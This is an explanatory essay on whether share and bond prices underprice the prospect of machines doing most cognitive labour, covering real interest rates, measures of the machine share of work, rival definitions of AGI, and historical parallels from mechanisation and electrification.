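# Are markets underpricing AI? The argument that machines could do most cognitive labour within a decade

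## What does it mean to say that markets underprice AI?

Some forecasters and investors think that machines will do most of the world's cognitive labour within about ten years, and that share and bond prices do not yet reflect this. Cognitive labour is paid work that consists of thinking, deciding, writing, calculating or communicating, rather than moving things. On Sunday 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI able to do most or all cognitive labour. Huang was congratulating OpenAI, which had trained its new model GPT-6 Astra on roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that Nvidia's shares fell 2% when American stock exchanges reopened on Tuesday after Labor Day.

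Roytburg suggested that investors either did not believe Huang or had already priced AGI in, meaning that they had paid for it before the announcement. A third possibility is that the post contained little news. Investors already knew about Astra, and Huang had declared AGI before, on a podcast in March, when Nvidia's shares slipped 0.3%. Eleven days before the post, on a call about Nvidia's earnings, he had dismissed such milestones as "kind of senseless", as Duprey (2026) recounts in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*. Other shares rose on the same Tuesday. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, gained 15%, and SoftBank, a large backer of OpenAI, gained 2%. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that traders sell Nvidia to raise money for purchases like these. The 2% fall in Nvidia's shares is therefore compatible with investors thinking more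 highly of AI than they had the week before, and one share's movement on one day is weak evidence in any case.

### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the case for underpricing runs like this:

1. Machines could do most cognitive labour within about ten years.
2. Investors who expected this would pay different prices for bonds and shares.
3. They do not pay those prices.
4. So AI is underpriced.

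Many people close to the technology accept premise 1. In their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write that laboratory leaders and researchers are converging on the view that AI may match human thinking in virtually all fields within the coming decade, and that some leaders suggest less than five years. *The Cognitive Revolution*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, predicts that machines will do 99.9% of cognitive work "in the near future". But Sequoia counts every payroll run and route calculation as cognitive work, so its figure could come true even if people think as much as they do now.

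Premise 1 is too weak as worded, because investors can agree that machines "could" take over most cognitive labour and still disagree about whether shares are underpriced. Suppose a company's shares will be worth $300 each if this happens and $100 if it does not. Ignoring risk and the wait, investors who give it a 10% chance will pay $120 a share (10% of $300 plus 90% of $100). Someone who gives it a 50% chance will value the same share at $200 and think it badly underpriced. For the argument to work, premise 1 has to mean that the chance is higher than the one built into current prices, which is much harder to show.

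The example also shows how prices reflect expectations about the future. *What the markets really think about AI*, a commentary in The Japan Times (2025), pointed out that financial markets pool the views of many investors who are risking money on them. If those investors thought AI might transform the economy, their trades should have affected prices. Detecting that effect takes a few ideas from finance.

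### Present value, yields and real interest rates

Money due later is worth less than money in hand, because money in hand can earn a return in the meantime. If investors require 2% a year, $100 due in 30 years is worth about $55 today, since $55 growing at 2% for 30 years becomes $100. If they require 5%, it is worth about $23. Each of these sums is the payment's present value, which is the payment divided by (1 + r)^30, where r is the required annual return. A share gives its owner a claim on a long series of future profits, so its price is the sum of their present values.

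A bond's yield comes from doing the same calculation in reverse. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) defines the yield on a bond that costs V today and pays 1 after h years as V^(−1/h) − 1. A buyer who pays $55 for the $100 bond earns 2% a year. If the price drops to $23, the next buyer earns 5% a year. Yields therefore rise when bond prices fall, and a modest change in a long bond's yield means a large change in its price.

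Inflation complicates this, because $100 will buy less in 30 years than it does now. If an ordinary bond yields 5% and investors expect inflation of 3%, the real interest rate is about 2%. But nobody can observe expected inflation directly, and economists' estimates of it are shaky. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish therefore used bonds that already adjust for inflation. The American ones are called TIPS. After a year of 3% inflation, the US Treasury raises the face value of a $1,000 TIPS bond to $1,030 and pays interest on the larger sum. The yield on such a bond is a real interest rate, apart from some allowance for risk and for how easily investors can sell it. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on March 31, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%. That was the highest in 20 or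 25 years, though in Halperin's view still within the historical range.

The last idea is the efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices reflect available information and so are hard to beat. If it were public knowledge that a $100 share would trade at $150 next month, people would buy it today until the price was close to $150. Prices can still be wrong under this hypothesis. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concede that the current price of anything is almost certainly wrong, but argue that nobody knows in which direction. They tell the story of the economist Armen Alchian, who was working at the research organisation RAND in 1954 when the United States announced its first hydrogen bomb tests. The government had not disclosed which metal the bomb used. Alchian noticed that the share price of lithium producers had jumped 461% while those of other candidates had stayed flat, and correctly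 concluded that the metal was lithium. That case differs from AI because some people already knew which metal the bomb used, while nobody yet knows when machines will do most cognitive labour.

### Running the argument backwards

Premises 2 and 3 by themselves show only that investors do not expect machines to do most cognitive labour soon. The conclusion that investors are mistaken, and so that something is underpriced, also depends on the forecast in premise 1. Someone who trusts investors more than that forecast can accept premises 2 and 3 and reject the forecast instead. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) does this in an appendix. It argues that if transformative AGI were on the way, interest rates would be high, AI assets would be expensive and the companies that AI could replace would be cheap, and it checks market prices for signs that investors expect it.

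The modern debate goes back to *AGI and the EMH* (EMH stands for efficient market hypothesis), which Chow and colleagues posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. They argued that people who expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would see less reason to save, whether they expected it to bring a boom or human extinction. This would push up long-term real interest rates, yet the American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at only 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI is probably decades away, as investors seem to think, or markets are inefficient and investors are radically underestimating how soon it will come. They leaned towards the first explanation, but noted that anyone who nevertheless expected transformative AI soon could, if right, profit greatly by betting on higher interest rates. They also described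 their argument as one model to weigh among several, though others often omit this caveat when they repeat it.

The strength of the reversal depends on whether the people who set prices have thought about transformative AI. One reader of the 2023 post suspected that traders had not assigned it any probability, high or low. Others replied that traders could hardly have missed such a heavily publicised industry. The doubt was more reasonable then than it is now. In February 2026 the stock market fell as an essay by Citrini spread. The essay, written as if from June 2028, described AI wiping out white-collar jobs and, with them, consumer spending. David Beckworth, who interviewed Halperin for the Mercatus Center, called the link alleged, but Halperin took the episode as showing how far ahead investors look. In a July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi found that US government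 bond yields moved around the time of 30 releases of major AI models, and read this as a sign that investors take transformative AI seriously. Neither the fall in the stock market nor the movement in bond yields shows that investors forecast AI well.

Their finding is awkward for everyone else as well, because yields fell when the reasoning of the 2023 post implied they would rise. Premise 2 may be wrong about which prices investors would pay, a possibility left out of the choice between long timelines and inefficient markets. In Caleb Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), for instance, rates can fall even as AI greatly speeds up growth. The economist Eugene Fama described the general problem in 1970, which is that anyone who compares actual prices with the "correct" ones is testing both the market's efficiency and a theory of what correct prices would be. If the theory is wrong,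 low interest rates are evidence neither against AGI nor that investors have overlooked it.

Premise 1 could also be true without the interest-rate test clearly detecting it. In the academic version of their argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish define the benign kind of transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. In a footnote, they consider defining it instead as technology that can perform all cognitive tasks, but they treat the difference as unimportant because such technology would plausibly produce that sort of growth anyway. The difference matters if growth turns out to be much lower. Halperin has since said that growth of 5% a year, which would be astounding by American standards, would be hard to detect from interest rates. If machines came to do most cognitive labour and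 growth rose only to 5%, premise 1 would be true but the bond market might barely show it.

### Cheap shares, faster growth, earlier dates

People who say markets underprice AI may mean that the shares of AI companies are too cheap, that investors underestimate the future growth of the whole economy, or that investors underestimate how soon the change will come. Someone could be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

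The claim about shares is the most familiar and the hardest to connect with AGI. In an appendix to the 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish simplify a share price to P = D/r, yearly profit divided by the return investors require. If a company earns $10 a share every year for ever and investors require 5%, each share is worth $200. If AI doubles the profit to $20 but faster growth pushes the required return up to 12%, the share falls to $167 despite the higher profit. Shareholders may not receive the extra profit, either. Halperin told Roytburg that competition could leave AI laboratories like Uber and Lyft, which earn money but are far less profitable than Google or Apple, and governments might take the gains for themselves. One reader of the appendix objected that the price of chipmakers' shares relative to all others should still be informative, because chipmakers are mostly listed on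 stock exchanges, are hard to displace and do well whenever demand for computing is about to rise. That seems fair, but it is a narrower claim than that AI shares in general are cheap.

AI could raise economic growth without making the companies that sell it very profitable, because competition could keep their margins thin while customers get most of the benefit. Someone who expects this should find AI shares expensive, but can still think that investors underestimate growth. The evidence for that would be in real interest rates, which, by Halperin's rule of thumb, should rise by about one percentage point for each extra percentage point of growth. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are making a claim about growth when they talk of 5% or 10% a year or more.

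People who agree about everything else can disagree about how soon the change will come. At a required return of 5%, a gain of $100 is worth $61 today if it arrives in ten years and $23 if it arrives in thirty, so investors who fully expected the change but had the date wrong would misprice it badly. Halperin disagrees with the laboratories largely about timing. He thinks a rapid acceleration is quite possible in the long run, if machines come close to replacing human labour altogether, but he sees no sign in interest rates that investors expect one in the next five or ten years, or perhaps even twenty.

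Some people who expect the change soon have acted on that belief. Chow and colleagues mention Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote publicly of betting against 30-year government bonds, and Halperin notes that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars on the belief that another industrial revolution is close. Many of them also have something to sell. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He plainly does, since his company sells AI chips, and that is a reason to look for better evidence than his declaration.

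Others see a bubble in AI shares. *'We could hit a wall'* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the Bank of England warned of a possible "sharp correction" in the shares of AI-linked companies, and that the International Monetary Fund saw valuations heading towards those of the dotcom boom. Huang does not think a downturn is imminent, though Ma (2026) thought his reasons resembled those people gave during past bubbles. The central bankers feared that shares would slump if AI proved less transformative than investors hoped. If they are right, shareholders are already paying for a transformation, which is hard to reconcile with Halperin's view that bond investors do not expect one within ten years.

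## How can the share of cognitive labour done by machines be measured?

Judging whether investors have priced in AGI requires specifying how much of the world's cognitive labour machines would do once it exists. One way is to define AGI by the machine share, which is the proportion of cognitive labour that machines do. This share runs from zero, where people do all the work, to 100%, where machines do, and AGI covers the upper half of that range.

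Tom Davidson worked this idea out in detail in a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can perform roughly 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether as one system or many specialised ones, and grades weaker AI by the percentage of tasks it can perform. Each task counts according to its economic value in 2020. The economist Daniel Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, describes a looser version called task encroachment, in which machines gradually and unpredictably take on more of the tasks that people used to do. Sam Altman has also moved away from a single finish line, saying in 2024 that AGI no longer seemed like "a moment in time", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

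Sequoia Capital makes the boldest claim about the machine share, predicting that machines will do 99.9% of cognitive work, whereas it says people did 99% a century ago. It expects this change "not because humans will think less" but because machines will compute far more. Sequoia's essay is an investor's statement of the believers' position, not evidence for it. The essay defines physical work as force times distance, which anyone can measure, but defines cognitive work only as thinking, which has no agreed unit, so nobody can check the 99.9% figure.

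### Original tasks, quantity and spending

In a hypothetical economy, people at first do 100 hours of cognitive work at $50 an hour and machines do none. Machines then take over the tasks that filled 60 of those hours. People still work 100 hours at $50, but they now spend 60 of them on new tasks. Machine work is so cheap that customers buy 10,000 hour-equivalents of it at $0.10 each, far more than the 60 hours it replaced. An hour-equivalent is the amount of machine work that would take a person an hour.

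| Measure | Calculation | Machine share |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the original tasks | 60 of the original 100 hours | 60% |
| Share of the quantity of work | 10,000 of 10,100 hours and hour-equivalents | 99% |
| Share of spending | $1,000 of $6,000 | 17% |

All three figures describe the same economy, in which people work as many hours as before and earn the same pay. The claim that machines do 99% of the thinking could therefore mislead someone into picturing mass unemployment.

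Machines account for 99% of the quantity of work but 17% of the spending because machine work is so cheap. The 60 hours of work that machines took over used to cost $3,000 and now cost $6. Nobody was buying the other 9,940 hour-equivalents at $50 an hour. If the price fell further, to one cent an hour-equivalent, and customers bought five times as much machine work, the machine share of quantity would rise to 99.8% while the share of spending fell to 9%.

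This matters to anyone valuing AI companies, because the companies can collect only what customers spend. Sequoia suggests that cognitive work could make up about half of a $120 trillion world economy. The 99.9% refers to the quantity of work and that half refers to spending, so multiplying them doesn't show that machines would earn almost $60 trillion a year. Inferring the quantity of work from spending can also mislead. Estimates put AI's market size in 2023 at $10 billion to $100 billion, and Davidson took this as a sign that AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, but noted that AI's effect on the economy might exceed its sales. In the worked example, machines replace $3,000 of human work but bring in only $1,000, nearly all of it from work that people never did.

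Spending has the advantage that companies already record it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes dividing a laboratory's computing costs by its total research spending to measure how far AI has automated AI research. Computing costs include training new models as well as running models that do researchers' work, so the paper suggests combining this figure with another that separates the two.

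A broader version, which the economist Phil Trammell calls the network-adjusted capital share, counts human labour anywhere in the supply chain, so even a fully automatic factory still depends on the people who built its machines. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a podcast with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, notes that in this sense nothing has yet been completely automated. This measure is useful for testing claims of full automation, but it is too strict for judging whether machines do most office work, because the machine share stays below 100% until robots build all the robots.

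The machine share of spending need not stay low. People in the example keep their $50 wage because they find new tasks that machines cannot do. If machines could also do those tasks for $0.10 an hour, competition would push the wage down to $0.10. People would then earn $10 for their 100 hours, and the machine share of spending would jump from 17% to 99%. In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo considers an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages there move towards the cost of the computing needed to reproduce what a person does, and labour's share of national income tends towards zero, although people may keep some work that growth does not depend on. A low machine share of spending alongside an enormous quantity of machine work therefore suggests that people still do something machines cannot, or that customers insist on a person doing it.

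### Work machines could do and work they do

At a summit in India in February 2026, Altman said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, Outlook Business reported. That would put the machine share of capacity above 50%, but the machine share of labour done could be lower, because data centres could have the capacity long before companies use it.

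Davidson says AI can "readily perform" a task if companies would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year by making it a priority. AI can "readily automate" the task only if there are also enough computers to run it in place of everyone who now does the task. Neither definition requires a company to have replaced anyone. Suppose an AI can handle every kind of insurance claim, the available chips could run it on a tenth of all claims, and insurers have so far tried it on one claim in a hundred. The machine share of claims handling is then 100% by the first definition, 10% by the second, and 1% if measured by actual use.

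The gap between what AI could automate and what it does automate could last for years. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post accompanying the report, Davidson guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He guessed that going from use in 20% of economic tasks to use in more than 95% would take about ten years, because of caution, resistance from workers and the usual delays in adopting technology. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that a new system's effects depend so much on how it is used that people can only judge in retrospect whether it was AGI. Measuring actual use avoids that problem, but the figures arrive late. Investors have to buy shares before they know how widely companies will use a model, so what machines could do is an early but unreliable guide.

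### Why mechanical arithmetic was not AGI

Arithmetic shows why tasks need to be weighted. *agi (disambiguation)* recounts that in 1947 Alan Turing described machines that could do any job of a "human computer", a person employed to calculate, in a ten-thousandth of the time. Machines later took over nearly all such work. A person who does one addition every ten seconds completes 720,000 in a working year of 2,000 hours, while a chip that does a billion a second can do the same number in less than a thousandth of a second. If every calculation counts equally, machines passed Sequoia's 99.9% long ago. Nobody called this AGI, because calculating had been a small part of the thinking employers paid people to do, and the machines could not do other parts, such as answering letters. Weighting each task by the wages it used to earn gives arithmetic a modest share of the total, however many sums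 the machines do.

The weights depend on the year they come from. The Computer History Museum's *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* lists telephone operators, punched-card operators and the secretarial pool among the workers few people now notice are gone. Davidson guesses that machines and other methods may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture. Machines might therefore already do most cognitive labour if it is measured against a list of tasks from 1700.

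Julian Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, uses the history of automation to argue against any economic definition of AGI. Computers check spelling, desktop publishing ended typesetting as a trade and the printing press replaced monks who copied manuscripts, so on a literal reading of such a definition "we have reached AGI several times". That is an exaggeration, since those three jobs together never made up most cognitive labour, but the underlying problem is real. If the list of tasks stays fixed at January 2025, Togelius objects, AGI will mean something else next year. If the list includes every task that people will ever invent, nobody can test whether a machine meets the definition. Statisticians who measure the cost of living have a similar problem, because what people buy changes. They fix a basket of goods, state its year and replace it from time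 to time, and a list of tasks can work in the same way.

From here on, "machine share" means the share of the original tasks that machines actually do, unless another measure is named. The original tasks are the cognitive work that employers paid people to do in the mid-2020s, weighted by pay. Work that machines could do but do not yet do is always marked as such. This measure suits the argument about markets because cheap computing alone cannot push it to 99%, and it does not fall when machine work gets cheaper. It is harder to calculate than a share of spending because someone has to list the tasks.

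*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on realistic work, offers a starting point by sorting tasks into digital and non-digital ones. It uses O*NET, a US Department of Labor survey of the activities and abilities each occupation requires. Occupations with more digital tasks also scored higher on economists' existing measures of non-routine cognitive work, so the sorting looks reasonable for office jobs. But it will miss the thinking done in manual jobs. Davidson counts anything the human brain does at work as cognitive labour, including a plumber making sense of what is in front of them.

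### Rival definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to a machine share above 50%, but the definition doesn't list tasks, specify a year or weights, or exclude physical work. People can therefore disagree about whether a given model qualifies. The policy writer Dean Ball suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 and called for clearer milestones.

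*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, instead measures AI against the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They adapted tests that psychologists use on people and scored models on ten abilities. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 57%. It was near human level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics and far below it in speed, memory, vision and hearing. The score does not measure the share of cognitive labour done by machines. A model with a poor memory might be unable to do most jobs from start to finish, or companies might get round the weakness by giving it a good filing system. An investor cannot tell from the score which is true.

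Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, made the standard of a well-educated adult more concrete with a list of ten tasks. Roytburg mentions writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Most well-educated adults would fail at the screenplay. The list is good for exposing gaps in a model's abilities, but an AI could fail several items and still do most paid cognitive work, because very little of that work depends on abilities such as following a film's humour.

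The test for AGI that Huang gave in March was whether AI could create a company worth $1 billion. Gil Luria told Roytburg that this would remain hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an AI agent alone, had built such a company. Even then, machines could be doing very little of the world's cognitive labour. According to Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. That would be about 0.2% of the $50 trillion or so that Davidson estimates the world pays for labour each year.

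When Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived, he did not mention his earlier test. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither he nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who made a similar claim, gave a definition or threshold. Naming a test would not have settled everything, because a model's score can depend on the software used to run it. On ARC-AGI-3, in which models explore unfamiliar environments without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

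Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that existing systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. Only definitions based on performance supported the claim. Economic definitions gave no verdict because they required evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and used sources from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may not hold for newer models, but economic definitions still require evidence of replacement. The share of cognitive labour done by machines provides that evidence, and it can be measured without first agreeing on what counts as AGI. Two people who disagree about whether Astra is AGI can still agree that machines do 5% or 30% of the original tasks, and can ask what figure stock prices imply for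 2036.

### What the share can hide

The share of cognitive labour done by machines may rise steadily and still be a poor guide to when the economy will change. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that the change depends on AI agents crossing thresholds in coordination as well as in individual skill. Imas notes that the abilities of single agents have grown exponentially while the wider economy looks almost unchanged, and expects the effects to reach wages before employment. If the threshold argument is right, machines could take over many tasks with little visible effect on the economy until they became good at working together.

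The share also doesn't account for quality. A machine that handles customers' complaints badly for a few cents adds as much to it as one that handles them well. Supervision makes the share even harder to measure. Halperin told Roytburg about asking GPT-5.6 to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model finished the job, but Halperin had to sit "babysitting it for three hours". Recording the whole task as machine work would leave out those three hours.

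*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) builds this distinction into a model of the labour market. It divides each job into execution, such as drafting a contract, and evaluation, such as deciding whether the draft is good enough, and assumes that people always do some of the evaluation. In the model, even if AI can do the same share of tasks in two jobs, a job made up mostly of drafting loses more human labour per contract as AI improves than one made up mostly of checking. The number of contracts may grow as they get cheaper, so total employment could rise or fall.

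Taking responsibility for a decision may take hardly any time. Sequoia is confident about the 99.9%, but it expects people to go on making choices and answering for them, and gives the example of a treaty that a machine drafts and a person signs. When tasks are weighted by hours, the signature barely affects the machine share, and new work does not affect it at all. In the worked example, people spend 60 of their 100 hours on tasks that did not exist before, but the machine share would still be 60% if they had been unemployed for those hours.

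## What does the mechanisation of physical work show?

Sequoia Capital says physical work went from 99% biological to 99.9% machine in about two centuries, and it expects cognitive work to follow a similar curve much faster. The mechanisation of physical work is the closest we have to a completed case of machines taking over a whole category of human work, so it makes a very high machine share of cognitive work easier to believe. It gives less support to the claim that the change could come within ten years, because mechanisation took about twenty times as long.

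### Checking the 99.9%

Sequoia gives no source for its percentages, but other figures allow a rough check. *Technology*, an undated lecture page, puts the capacity of all the prime movers in the United States at more than 35 billion horsepower. A prime mover is anything that turns energy into motion, including a human body. A person can sustain about 75 watts, or a tenth of a horsepower, according to Visualizing Energy's *How the power of machines transformed the world*. At that rate, all 340 million Americans together would supply 34 million horsepower, or about a thousandth of the total, which agrees with Sequoia's 99.9%.

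This is a share of capacity, though, and most engines are idle most of the time. But if American machines delivered on average only 1% of their capacity and every American worked day and night, the machines would still do 91% of the work. Nobody works day and night, so "nearly all" seems safe, although the exact share is uncertain.

The starting figure of 99% muscle is less reliable. The energy historian Vaclav Smil (2004) notes in *World History and Energy* that southern and eastern England had 5,624 watermills in the late eleventh century, one for every 350 people. If each mill delivered one kilowatt, it added about 4% to what those people's muscles could supply, though counting oxen would lower the percentage. By 1849 American steam engines had a capacity of 920 megawatts and waterwheels 500, according to Strata of the World's *Book* (2018), a review of Smil's *Energy and Civilization*.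 Together that is 1.9 million horsepower, at least 19% of the country's total capacity, which was less than 10 million horsepower including people and animals. The waterwheels did more than twice as much work as the steam engines despite their smaller capacity, because they were idle less often.

The percentage also depends on what counts as work. Sequoia's claim covers only motion, but *Mass, Energy, Efficiency in the US Economy* (Ayres, 2005) also counts heat for furnaces and homes as "useful work". Fires supplied heat long before engines existed, so by that definition muscle never did close to 99% of the work. *Fossil-Fueled Civilization* (Smil, 2017) estimates that food and fodder, the fuel of muscles, made up 20% to 60% of all energy used in preindustrial Europe, but only 2% or 3% in the richest societies by the 1960s.

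Machines spread unevenly even as a source of motion, which national and world totals don't show. In 1869, American factories had 114 horsepower of equipment for every 100 production workers, according to Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*. The workers' own muscles could supply about 10 horsepower, so machines had 92% of the combined capacity. Yet only 34% of manufacturing establishments reported using power in 1880 and 33% in 1900, even though total horsepower more than tripled in between, according to census figures reprinted in Hopkins and Bond's *Power Comparative Summary 1870 To 1900*. Farms mechanised later still. *The Contributions of Muscle and Machine Work to Land and Labor Productivity* (Steenwyk, Heun and Brockway, 2022) estimates that people and animals still did about 80% of the physical work on the world's farms in 1950.

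So the machine share in one sector was 20% eighty years after it had exceeded 90% in another. Anyone who extrapolates from programming, where AI has gone furthest, to all cognitive labour assumes that the lags between sectors will be much shorter this time.

### Cloth and crops

James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, invented in 1764, let one worker spin eight threads at once, and later versions raised this to eighty, according to Sequoia Capital. Clothing became cheap and people bought far more of it. The economist James Bessen has estimated that machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of American factory weavers grew. Because each yard needed only a fiftieth of the labour, employment could grow only if the mills sold more than fifty times as much cloth. In Bessen's explanation, sales rose that much because most people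 had owned very few clothes, but once people had plenty of cloth, demand no longer kept pace and further automation cut jobs.

The growth in factory weaving did little to help the craftsmen it displaced. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, cite historians who found that British factories wiped out the handloom weavers and frame knitters quite rapidly after 1815. Those craftsmen had spent years learning a trade, but the mills mostly needed people to do simple, gruelling work beside a machine, so the early Industrial Revolution replaced expert jobs with inexpert ones.

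Farming went differently because people can't eat fifty times as much food. More than 75% of American workers farmed in 1800 and about 1% do now, by Sequoia's figures. A farmer ploughing the Great Plains in 1900 with six large horses controlled about 5 kilowatts of power, and Smil estimates that his great-grandson would control more than 250 in a tractor. Three-quarters of the country would be out of work if the people who left the land hadn't found other jobs. Many of those jobs were new. Autor and Thompson report that about 60% of Americans working in 2018 were in specialties that didn't exist in 1940.

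Steenwyk and colleagues found that between 1950 and 2012 the physical work done on each hectare of the world's cropland rose nearly 4.5-fold, while the food from each hectare nearly tripled. Some of the extra food came from fertiliser and irrigation, so the extra work contributed even less than these figures suggest. The returns to extra work diminished, and the same could easily happen with thinking. If machines do a thousand times as much thinking, the result need not be worth a thousand times as much, and forecasts of AI companies' profits have to allow for that.

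### Horses

The economist Wassily Leontief drew a grimmer comparison, suggesting that people's role in production might shrink as horses' role did when farmers bought tractors. A horse could do about eight times the work of a person, but it could supply only muscle power and was expensive to keep. In 1910 about a fifth of American farmland went to feeding working animals, according to Visualizing Energy. Once an engine could do a horse's job for less than the feed cost, farmers had no reason to breed replacements.

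High employment during the early stages of a technology is poor evidence about what happens when the technology becomes general enough to do the remaining jobs. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the number of American horses did not peak until 1917, as Strata of the World notes. For almost 150 years, someone could have pointed out that engines kept getting better and the country still had plenty of work for horses. Steam engines were too big and clumsy for most of what horses did, such as ploughing a field or delivering coal to a door, but the internal combustion engine was small enough for both.

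Unlike horses, people can own shares in the machines, vote to tax them, and retrain. Retraining would not help if machines could do every job, but owning shares and voting still would. Leontief's comparison is therefore a fair warning about wages but not about survival, since nobody decides how many people to keep by comparing their output with the cost of their food.

### Forty years of electric motors

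Economists most often compare AI with electrification, because the technology worked long before it brought much economic benefit. Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in 1882. By the late 1890s, in Smil's judgement, engineers had basically perfected the system of generating, transmitting and using electricity. By 1929, electric motors made up over 80% of the installed mechanical power in American industry. Smil describes this as a transition in "just three decades", which is fair if we count from when the system was ready, but it took 47 years from the opening of the first power stations.

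The economic historian Paul David explained why the gains took so long. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Every machine had to stand near the shaft, with those that needed the most power nearest. Many owners began by replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor and keeping the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, build lighter, single-storey factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Owners whose old factories still worked well had little reason to hurry. American manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's stations opened.

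A delay of this kind can matter as much to an investor as the technology itself. At a required return of 5%, a profit that arrives in forty years is worth less than a quarter as much today as one that arrives in ten. An investor in 1882 who correctly foresaw the electric factory, but expected its profits in 1892 rather than 1922, could have paid about four times what a share in it was worth.

Falling prices cause a separate difficulty. The real price of light fell by a factor of between 200 and 600 during the twentieth century, according to Strata of the World, so sellers had to sell at least 200 times as much light to keep their revenue level. Sequoia is right that cheap mechanical power created enormous demand, and cheap thinking probably will too, but if prices collapse, sellers can still end up with roughly the same revenue as before.

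### Engels' pause

Wages can also lag behind output for decades. Sequoia cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who calculated that British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only 12%. Allen called this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%.

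On these figures, real wages grew faster than output per worker after 1840 but had not quite caught up by 1900. Over the whole 120 years, output per worker grew to 2.8 times its original level (1.46 × 1.90) and real wages to 2.5 times (1.12 × 2.23). Sequoia says instead that wages caught up with productivity and then overtook it.

If British workers had received 60% of what the country produced in 1780, and the prices of what they made and what they bought had moved together, their share would have fallen to 46% by 1840 and recovered to 54% by 1900. The difference went to the owners of land, buildings and machines. Allen argued that the new technology raised the demand for capital, so profits rose first, and wages followed once those profits had paid for enough machinery. Britain also fought long wars and its population grew quickly in these years, so machinery may not be the only cause.

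Owners did better than workers for sixty years, but this is limited evidence for buying AI shares. Allen's figures lump all owners together, from landlords to mill owners, so they don't show whether the people who built or financed the new machines did especially well. They do show that a country can mechanise successfully while most of its inhabitants see little benefit for two generations. Sequoia concedes this and worries that a worker may have five years to adjust to the coming change, compared with the forty a farmhand's son had in the Industrial Revolution, though it offers no evidence for the five-year figure.

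### Could software spread faster than machinery?

The history of energy looks discouraging for anyone who expects quick change. Coal supplied 5% of the world's energy around 1840 and 50% by 1900. Oil and natural gas then grew at about the same pace or slightly slower, and Strata of the World quotes Smil's conclusion that a new fuel takes 50 to 75 years to capture a large share of the market. Smil's main reasons are the huge investment in infrastructure that each fuel needs and the inertia of existing systems. Smil does see energy transitions speeding up over the whole of human history, but only compared with changes that took thousands of years.

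The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) makes a similar case about AI in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July. Cowen accepts that AI is already very powerful, but he argues that people will have to rebuild nearly every institution around it, from charities to film studios, and that they will be slow to do so. It took the United States 40 years to distribute electricity properly. Cowen expects AI to take less time than that, but he thinks some people he knows at Anthropic are badly wrong to expect the whole change within a year or two.

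The natural reply is that AI needs far less new equipment and construction in each workplace. A factory owner who wanted the full benefit of electricity had to buy motors, remove the shafts and often put up a new building. A law firm already has computers and an internet connection, and it can switch to a better AI model the day a laboratory releases it. The heavy construction happens in data centres, each of which can serve thousands of workplaces.

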